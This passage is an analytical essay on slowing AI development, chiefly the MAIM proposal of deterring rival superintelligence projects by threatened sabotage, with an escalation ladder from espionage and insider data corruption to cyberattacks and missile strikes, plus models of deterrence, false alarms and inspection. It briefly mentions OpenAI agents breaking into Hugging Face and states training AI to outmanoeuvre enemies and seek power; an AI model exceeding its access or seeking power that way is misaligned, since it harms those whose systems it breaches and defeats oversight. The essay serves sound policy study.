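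Amodei considers a halt to AI development neither feasible nor desirable, partly because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first. Lifland thinks making AI safe will take many years of slower progress, and the American lead over China is much shorter than that. He therefore wants an immediate pause and an attempt to negotiate a joint slowdown with China. If the negotiations failed and China seemed determined to race, he would support resuming development as slowly as the competition allowed.

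In a joint slowdown, participants need proof that everyone is complying. After Anthropic slowed down earlier in 2026, Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee, told Fortune (2026) that the industry needs "predictable, verifiable pacing across the frontier, not just ad hoc decisions". The employees who signed *Pacing the Frontier* asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools for this. Without such tools, even a six-week joint pause would be risky for a company that kept its word, because a rival with 100,000 chips could complete a training run of 10²⁶ FLOP in a little over four weeks.

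## Deterrence by the threat of sabotage

MIRI's draft treaty lets a member sabotage a dangerous project when the treaty's other measures have failed. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) proposes relying on the threat of sabotage from the start. Under this proposal, called Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), a state that tries to gain sole control of superintelligence should expect rivals to wreck the project before it succeeds. The simplest form of MAIM does not require states to sign a treaty or admit inspectors. Dan Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, an American nonprofit. Eric Schmidt is a former chief executive of Google, and Alexandr Wang was running the data company Scale AI when the paper came out in March 2025.

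The idea of attacking data centres predates MAIM. In a 2023 article for *Time*, MIRI's co-founder Eliezer Yudkowsky called for an international halt to frontier AI development and said that participating countries should be willing to bomb a data centre that violated it. MAIM also relies on the threat of attack, but it does not require an international agreement.

### The argument and the ladder of responses

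In *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, a reply to critics, Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) expect that a state that alone had superintelligence would invent weapons faster than anyone could counter them, and perhaps disable its rivals' nuclear forces. A careless state could instead lose control of its AI, which would also endanger its rivals. Rivals would have a strong reason to intervene in either case, and they would not trust a promise of peaceful use.

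Hendrycks and Khoja think that rivals also have the means to sabotage AI projects. Training a frontier model takes billions of dollars' worth of hardware, in data centres so large and hot that developers cannot easily put them underground. Security at most AI companies is weak, and a powerful state could block the supply of advanced chips for months or years. Hendrycks and colleagues therefore present MAIM as a description of the great powers' current position as well as a policy.

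A state that wanted to stop a rival would start with the mildest measures:

| Step | Example | Main drawback for the attacker |
|---|---|---|
| Espionage | Spies or hackers learn what a company is training | The evidence may be incomplete or false |
| Covert sabotage | An insider corrupts the training data | The developer can go back to an earlier saved version |
| Open cyberattack | Hackers shut down a data centre's cooling or power | The rival may retaliate |
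| Physical attack | Missiles hit the data centre | Two nuclear powers may end up at war |
| Wider hostilities | The attacker strikes targets unrelated to AI | The conflict is no longer about one project |

The gradual steps give the rival a chance to back down. They also help the attacker, which may not know in advance how much force it needs.

Hendrycks and colleagues propose several measures to keep sabotage from escalating. States would tell each other which projects they consider intolerable and how they would respond. They would improve their cyber weapons so that they would not have to use missiles, and build large data centres far from cities so that an attack would kill fewer people. They would also avoid hardening those data centres too much, and use inspections to tell a bid for dominance from an ordinary commercial service. There is a precedent for agreeing to stay vulnerable in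 the 1972 treaty in which the United States and the Soviet Union limited their own missile defences.

It is unclear whether MAIM describes the present situation. Wildeford and Delaney, in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won’t work*, complain that Hendrycks and colleagues do not separate what states will do from what they should do. A defender of the MAIM paper replied beneath the article that AI projects are vulnerable now and that states should keep them so. The projects are vulnerable, but deterrence also requires some state to threaten them. In MIRI's *Refining MAIM* (2025), David Abecassis asks why governments are not already threatening or sabotaging each other's AI projects, apart from restricting chip exports. One possible answer comes from Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*. They expect policymakers to dismiss superintelligence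 as science fiction until they see concrete evidence of it, and they think China does not yet appear bent on racing to build it.

### How likely sabotage has to be

A simple model shows what the threat has to achieve. Suppose a state gains G if its bid succeeds and loses L if a rival sabotages it. The probability of effective sabotage is p. On average, the bid is worth:

(1 − p) × G − p × L

The threat deters the state when this is negative, which happens when:

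p > G / (G + L)

The numbers that follow are illustrative, because nobody has measured these quantities. With a gain of 10 and a loss of 2, sabotage has to be more than 83% likely (10/12) to deter the state. This probability, p, is the chance that the rival discovers the project in time, decides to attack and succeeds. If the rival has an 80% chance of detecting the project, a 50% chance of deciding to attack and a 70% chance of succeeding, p is only 28% (0.8 × 0.5 × 0.7). The bid is still worth 6.6 on average, so the state goes ahead.

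| Change to the example | p | Threshold | Does the threat deter? |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 28% | 83% | No |
| The rival detects every bid | 35% | 83% | No |
| The rival has time for three independent attacks | 39% | 83% | No |
| Fear of losing control of its own AI cuts the state's expected gain to 4 | 28% | 67% | No |
| Detection, willingness and success all rise to 95% | 86% | 83% | Yes |
| Wider punishment raises the loss to 30 | 28% | 25% | Yes |

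The last row shows why the upper steps of the ladder matter. Abecassis distinguishes deterrence by denial, which convinces a state that its project will fail, from deterrence by punishment, which makes the state regret the attempt even if the project succeeds. He doubts that sabotage can do enough to make projects fail, so he expects MAIM to depend on punishment, which is more likely to escalate. A government may also be less willing to carry out a bigger threat. If the chance that it acts falls from 50% to 20%, p drops to 11%, and even a loss of 30 no longer deters.

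The model assumes that successful sabotage ends the project, but Abecassis thinks sabotage would usually only delay it. Suppose the state eventually recovers 60% of the gain after an attack. It then receives 6, minus the loss of 2, for a net gain of 4, so even certain sabotage would not deter it.

Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr (2025) raise a related objection in *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage*, a RAND commentary. They point out that a state that gives up its project loses much the same thing as one whose project a rival destroys. In the model, this makes L small, because L counts only what the state loses by trying instead of giving up. If L is 0.5, the threshold rises to 95%.

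Hendrycks and Khoja answer that MAIM can be useful even if it fails to stop a determined state. The state would have to spend money protecting its project, which would leave less for research, and it might choose less provocative methods. If it ignored repeated warnings, other governments would learn something about its intentions. This defence is reasonable, but a threat that only slows a race is weaker than the name MAIM implies. The better argument for full deterrence, which Abecassis concedes, is that leaders often avoid large risks. A government might refuse to stake hundreds of billions of dollars on a project with a 28% chance of being wrecked, even if trying were worthwhile on average.

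### Why nuclear deterrence needs less

Under mutual assured destruction, the doctrine that MAIM's name echoes, a state that launches a nuclear attack expects the victim's surviving weapons to devastate it. If that loss is 1,000 and the gain is still 10, the threshold falls to about 1%, so each government can be deterred even if it seriously doubts that the other would retaliate. MAIM threatens only a single project, which is a much smaller loss, so its threat has to be much more certain to deter.

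Wildeford and Delaney list seven features that made nuclear deterrence work. Everyone recognises a nuclear attack as a red line, can see the missiles coming and can tell who launched them. Enough of the victim's weapons would survive to retaliate, and they would reach their targets. The weapons do not launch themselves, and both sides understand all this. Wildeford and Delaney argue that MAIM lacks four of these features and may lack the other three.

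Hendrycks and Khoja reply that this is the wrong test, because nuclear deterrence relies on the threat of retaliation after an attack, whereas MAIM relies on the threat of stopping a project before it succeeds. A state can sabotage a data centre without having weapons that can survive a first strike. The victim also does not have to know who did it, since the risk of losing the project can deter either way. They compare MAIM to American efforts to disrupt Iran's nuclear programme.

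They are right about surviving weapons and largely right about attribution. But prevention depends more than retaliation does on seeing the danger in time and on the attack succeeding. A nuclear power can respond after missiles have landed, but on MAIM's premises, it is too late to act once a rival has superintelligence.

*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) draws a similar contrast mathematically. In a nuclear standoff, the more destructive a war would be, the more a state must stand to gain before it strikes first. In the paper's model of a race to build AGI, a worse catastrophe has no such effect, because the leader faces no retaliation and a state that holds back does not make the catastrophe less likely.

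MAIM can be read as an attempt to supply the missing penalty for racing. The model's result depends on the assumption that holding back achieves nothing. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) reject that assumption in *Against racing to AGI*. They argue that when one state races, its rivals become more likely to race too, because those rivals conclude that they have no choice.

### What an alarm is worth

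Someone also has to decide which projects are dangerous. In another illustrative example, an intelligence agency reviews 1,000 foreign AI projects, 5% of which are real bids for dominance. It detects 90% of the real bids but also raises a false alarm for 10% of the harmless projects. Inspections then reduce the false alarm rate to 1%.

| | Intelligence alone | With inspections |
|---|---|---|
| Real bids that set off an alarm | 45 of 50 | 45 of 50 |
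| Harmless projects that set off an alarm | 95 of 950 | About 10 of 950 |
| Share of alarms that are true | 32% | 83% |

Without inspections, a government that attacked after every alarm would hit about two harmless projects for each real bid. The rarer real bids are, the larger the share of alarms that are false. If real bids make up 1% of projects, only 8% of alarms are true without inspections, and 48% with them.

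An alarm with a one-third chance of being true justifies more spying but not a missile strike, though a frightened government might strike anyway. At these odds, attacking makes sense if missing a real bid for AI dominance would be more than about twice as bad as attacking a harmless project. MAIM's first premise is that a missed bid could mean permanent subjugation, so a government that accepts it may attack on weak evidence. Inspections make such an attack less likely because they remove most of the false alarms.

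Jason Ross Arnold gives examples of both errors in *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (AI Frontiers, 2025). American officials might see China stockpiling advanced chips and conclude that it was racing ahead, when it was actually preparing a national cloud service. Or they might miss a new model design that needed few chips. The Chinese company DeepSeek surprised senior officials from both the Biden and Trump administrations when it released its R1 model in January 2025, partly because better algorithms had reduced the hardware the model needed.

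Arnold thinks that monitors should therefore track algorithms, model designs and efficient uses of data, as well as chips, compute and data centres. But they can count chips from outside more easily than they can observe new ideas. Spying on ideas could also give the spies' country information that helps it build superintelligence first, so the target company's government may not believe that the spies were only checking the company's progress.

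Hendrycks and Khoja respond that poor visibility would make any race to superintelligence dangerous, with or without MAIM. That is true, but MAIM requires governments to prepare attacks and announce that they may use them, and the consequences of a false alarm depend partly on those preparations. Hendrycks and Khoja's other reply, that MAIM includes transparency and verification, is more persuasive, but it means that the safer versions of MAIM need much of the cooperation that the basic version was supposed to do without.

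### Red lines and warning time

Hendrycks and colleagues' clearest red line is an "intelligence recursion", in which a large number of AI systems develop the next generation of AI without human researchers. Three of the seven conditions on Abecassis's checklist for deterrence concern red lines. A state must be unable to reach the forbidden goal without crossing the line, its rivals must be able to see when it crosses the line, and everyone must know where the line is.

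A recursion does not meet these conditions well. Companies already use AI for part of their research, and the share can grow a little with each new model. Wildeford and Delaney call this the "salami slicing" problem, because no single step seems worth a war. A company that sets out to build a better programming assistant may also produce a model that is better at AI research. The company may not know how much better until after training, and a foreign government would know less.

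Hendrycks and Khoja think a red line can be useful without being exact. American generals have said they might answer a sufficiently destructive cyberattack on critical infrastructure with nuclear weapons. They have not said how destructive it would have to be, and no rival has tested the threshold. Courts also enforce vague standards, such as laws that require people to act "reasonably". Governments could start with a vague line and clarify it by talking, or by responding early and mildly to a project that worries them.

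The power grid is an imperfect comparison, though, because everyone can tell when a grid has gone down, while an outsider can hardly tell whether AI does 90% of a company's research or all of it. Uncertainty about what has happened mostly leads to mistakes, even if a threat may be stronger when the response is left unclear.

The two sides also disagree about how much time there would be to respond. Abecassis warns that a recursion could move faster than any response and that this red line is the latest one possible. Hendrycks and Khoja say that most projections put the time from the start of a recursion to superintelligence at months to years. Even if they are right, the rival could not use all of that time. If a recursion took six months and the rival needed three to notice it and one to confirm it, two months would remain for all the steps of the escalation ladder, and a state that believed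 in gradual escalation might have to skip some.

Abecassis would draw the red line earlier, at the factories that make advanced chips or at the concentration of those chips in large data centres. A foreign government could monitor both more easily and would have more time to respond. But a red line that early would stop useful AI development, which Hendrycks and colleagues want to continue. A later line would allow more development, though rivals might not notice if someone crossed it.

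### Hidden projects and failed attacks

A state that expected sabotage could put a data centre underground, divide training between several sites or improve its security. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that these measures take time and money, and that an attempt to hide or harden a project would itself be a warning. But a state with nothing to hide also has good reasons to protect its data centres. Criminals want to steal model weights too, and security that keeps them out also hinders foreign intelligence services. *Superintelligence Strategy* recommends keeping dangerous AI away from terrorists, so a company that followed this advice could look as though it were preparing a bid for dominance.

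Sabotage may also do less damage than its planners hope. Stuxnet, the computer worm that damaged centrifuges at an Iranian enrichment plant, probably affected about 11% of those it could have reached, according to Abecassis. AI developers watch a training run closely and can restart it from a saved version. Staff who notice hardware failing can turn off the power before the attack spreads. In tabletop exercises Abecassis has taken part in, players representing the United States and China often sabotaged each other's AI projects, and development slowed but never stopped. He admits the sample is small.

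Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum conclude that deterrence could slow AI for a while but is unlikely to halt it for good, because attacks on large data centres do not stop people from finding better algorithms or designing better chips. With these advances, a dangerous project may eventually be too small to find. Hendrycks and Khoja want MAIM to prevent a dangerous race only "for some years", until states can move to a system with better verification.

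### The risk of war

A threat to sabotage AI can provoke a counter-threat. Wildeford and Delaney note that the American nuclear posture review of 2018 left open a nuclear response to a sufficiently damaging cyberattack. A Chinese government planning to disable an American data centre would have to consider that possibility, and might prefer the risk of American dominance. The United States could try to encourage this choice by threatening massive retaliation. Hatz describes a similar proposal by Seth Baum and colleagues, in which threats of retaliation protect essential AI infrastructure and so let rival AI powers coexist. This differs from MAIM, which depends on data centres remaining vulnerable to attack.

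Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum worry most about what happens once defences improve. AI may help companies find and fix their own software flaws, and governments may guard the largest projects closely. If cyberattacks and covert sabotage stopped working, missile strikes would be the only option left. A government might then fire at a data centre because it mistakenly believed that a rival was training its best model there. They also suggest that states might train their leading AI systems to outmanoeuvre an enemy, and so make those systems more inclined to seek power. But they add that states would probably train AI to serve their own interests anyway.

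Hendrycks and Khoja argue that critics blame MAIM for dangers that come from superintelligence itself. A country with a weak AI industry, such as Russia, might prefer outright war if it lost hope of sabotaging its rivals' projects or stealing their models. In their view, a known escalation ladder that starts with mild steps is safer than reacting in panic. They also reject the charge that sabotage is aggression, because they consider a bid for total dominance the aggressive act.

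The likelihood of a preventive attack is very uncertain. *Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) places Hendrycks and colleagues at the high end of expert opinion and a group led by Zachary Burdette of RAND at the low end. Rendall and colleagues find it hard to imagine China or the United States starting a war over an activity that looks harmless. They think this could change if a rival's AI were visibly improving itself at great speed, and note that the United States risked nuclear war over Soviet missiles in Cuba. An AI race could also make a conflict over Taiwan and its chip factories more likely.

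MAIM needs the threat of sabotage to be strongest early, while it could still prevent a dangerous project. If Rendall and colleagues are right, the threat is weakest in those years and strongest once the project has nearly succeeded.

### Proposals of 2026 that rely less on threats

Several analyses published in 2026 discuss ways to make an attack less tempting. Patell and Guest suggest that the United States could commit not to use powerful AI to threaten other countries' survival. It might make public promises that would be embarrassing to break, or write respect for other countries' sovereignty into the rules that govern how its models behave.

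They explain that a rival might not believe such promises, because a penalty that restrains the United States today might seem trivial once it could dominate everyone, and a later government might have different aims. Even imperfect promises might be enough, though. A rival that already doubted whether AI could bring total dominance, or whether the United States would use it that way, might need only a little more confidence to decide against war.

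In *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (2026), RAND researchers Frelinger and Mueller propose that the United States instead prepare by making its AI industry more resilient and developing ways to counter an enemy's AI-enabled weapons. The strategy tries neither to win the race nor to slow it down. In the model above, such defences reduce a rival's expected gain. Cutting that gain from 10 to 3 would lower the threshold for deterrence from 83% to 60%. That is still above the 28% in the example, so resilience would help deterrence more than it could replace it. Mazarr, in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, combines mutual restraint, assurance and resilience as an alternative to threats of preventive war.

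A government can build resilience without knowing what its rival is doing, which is an advantage over sabotage. But resilience could weaken MAIM, because the steps that let the American AI industry survive an accident or a criminal attack would also help it survive Chinese sabotage.

### Deterrence compared with inspection

| | Threat of sabotage | Inspection |
|---|---|---|
| Information needed | How close a rival is to superintelligence, and which attack would stop it | Whether a state is keeping to agreed limits |
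| Consent | None for the basic threat | The host must agree and keep agreeing |
| Private companies | Possible targets | Subject to rules that their government enforces |
| Accidents and misuse | Little direct effect | Useful if inspectors examine models and company controls |
| Failure under mistrust | States misread each other and attack too early | States refuse access or expel the inspectors |

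A government that relies on deterrence has to judge what a foreign AI project will be able to do and when, which AI developers often cannot predict even for their own models. This is harder than an inspector's job of checking declared chips and training runs against agreed limits.

Deterrence has the clear advantage of not needing the rival's consent. The United States could threaten a Chinese project, or China an American one, without years of negotiation, and neither could escape the threat by leaving a treaty. But the rival would have to agree to the measures that would make MAIM safer, such as building its data centres away from cities and allowing unannounced inspections.

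MAIM is particularly awkward for private companies. A company might train a more capable model to sell more subscriptions, but a foreign government might see the project as a national bid for dominance. Patell and Guest cite research showing that Chinese military analysts treated AlphaGo, Google DeepMind's Go-playing program, as a sign of American state power. The company's own government might know little about the project and have no legal power to stop it. A threat can deter only those who control the project, so a government would need strong domestic rules before it could make a company stop in response to a threat. Inspection also requires such rules, but it gives a company a declared standard and a way to show that it has met it.

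Neither approach does much about criminals who misuse an open-weight model. Deterrence is also poorly suited to accidents, because it works by influencing choices. Nobody at OpenAI chose to have its agents break into Hugging Face, and a foreign threat would not have repaired the company's security. Fear of sabotage could discourage a government from allowing especially reckless projects, as Hendrycks and colleagues hope, but it could also push developers to work faster and more secretly. Inspectors could find poor controls before an accident, but only if their mandate included them, since counting chips alone would not have revealed the failures that led to the Hugging Face attack.

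The threat of sabotage can remain in place even when relations are very bad, but each side becomes more likely to mistake ordinary activity for preparations for an attack. Countries that distrust each other may never start inspections. If they do, and the host later shuts inspectors out, other governments lose their best information, though they also get a warning that something may be wrong.

### Whether threats help or hinder inspectors

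Inspections and the threat of sabotage could support each other. Hendrycks and Khoja doubt that wary rivals would accept a voluntary halt without a way to detect and stop cheating. The threat of sabotage would give a state a reason to admit inspectors, who could show that its data centres were harmless. Inspectors would reduce false alarms, and a threat reserved for confirmed breaches would make states less likely to ignore the limits.

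Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum offer a way to think about this. Supporters of an AI race usually assume that racing is best whatever the rival does. Once Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum count the dangers of racing and the benefits of cooperation, the ranking changes:

| | Rival holds back | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| A state holds back | 5 | 0 |
| A state races | 3 | 1 |

Each number is the outcome's value to the state making the choice. The state now does best by holding back if its rival does the same, but still does better by racing if its rival races. With these values, it should hold back if it thinks there is more than a one-in-three chance that its rival will too. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum intend the numbers to show only the order of the outcomes, so the one-in-three figure is not an estimate. The table still shows how verification and enforcement differ, since verification makes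 a state more confident that its rival is holding back, while enforcement lowers the payoff of 3 that the state would get by cheating. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum mention severe economic sanctions as one form of enforcement, which would carry less risk of war than sabotage.

There is an equally practical argument that inspections and the threat of sabotage conflict. Inspectors would learn where data centres and their cooling equipment are, which network links matter and who has access. The same information would help a saboteur, so a state that feared attack would have good reason to keep inspectors away. Iran, for example, refuses to discuss inspections while it is under threat of attack.

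Abecassis points out that the argument for using threats to obtain inspections is also circular. A state must know that a dangerous project exists before it can threaten to sabotage it, but it wants inspections because it does not know whether such a project exists. It could threaten harmless AI projects or other targets until the rival admitted inspectors, which would amount to blackmail. The rival might refuse, or show inspectors only what it wanted them to see.

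Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum leave open whether states should pursue deterrence at all. It could allow time to develop better safety methods and negotiate, but might also create enough hostility to end the negotiations. They consider cooperation more reliable and think it need not be naive, since states can verify and enforce agreements.

The order in which states introduce threats and inspections probably matters. If two governments first agreed on what inspectors may see and which breaches would justify a response, each would know how to avoid an attack. They could also keep the inspectors' technical findings from their armed forces, though a suspicious host might doubt that they had. The strategic ambiguity that Hendrycks and Khoja consider an asset would work against such an agreement, because a state that cannot tell which findings would lead to sabotage has a reason to hide even its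 harmless projects.
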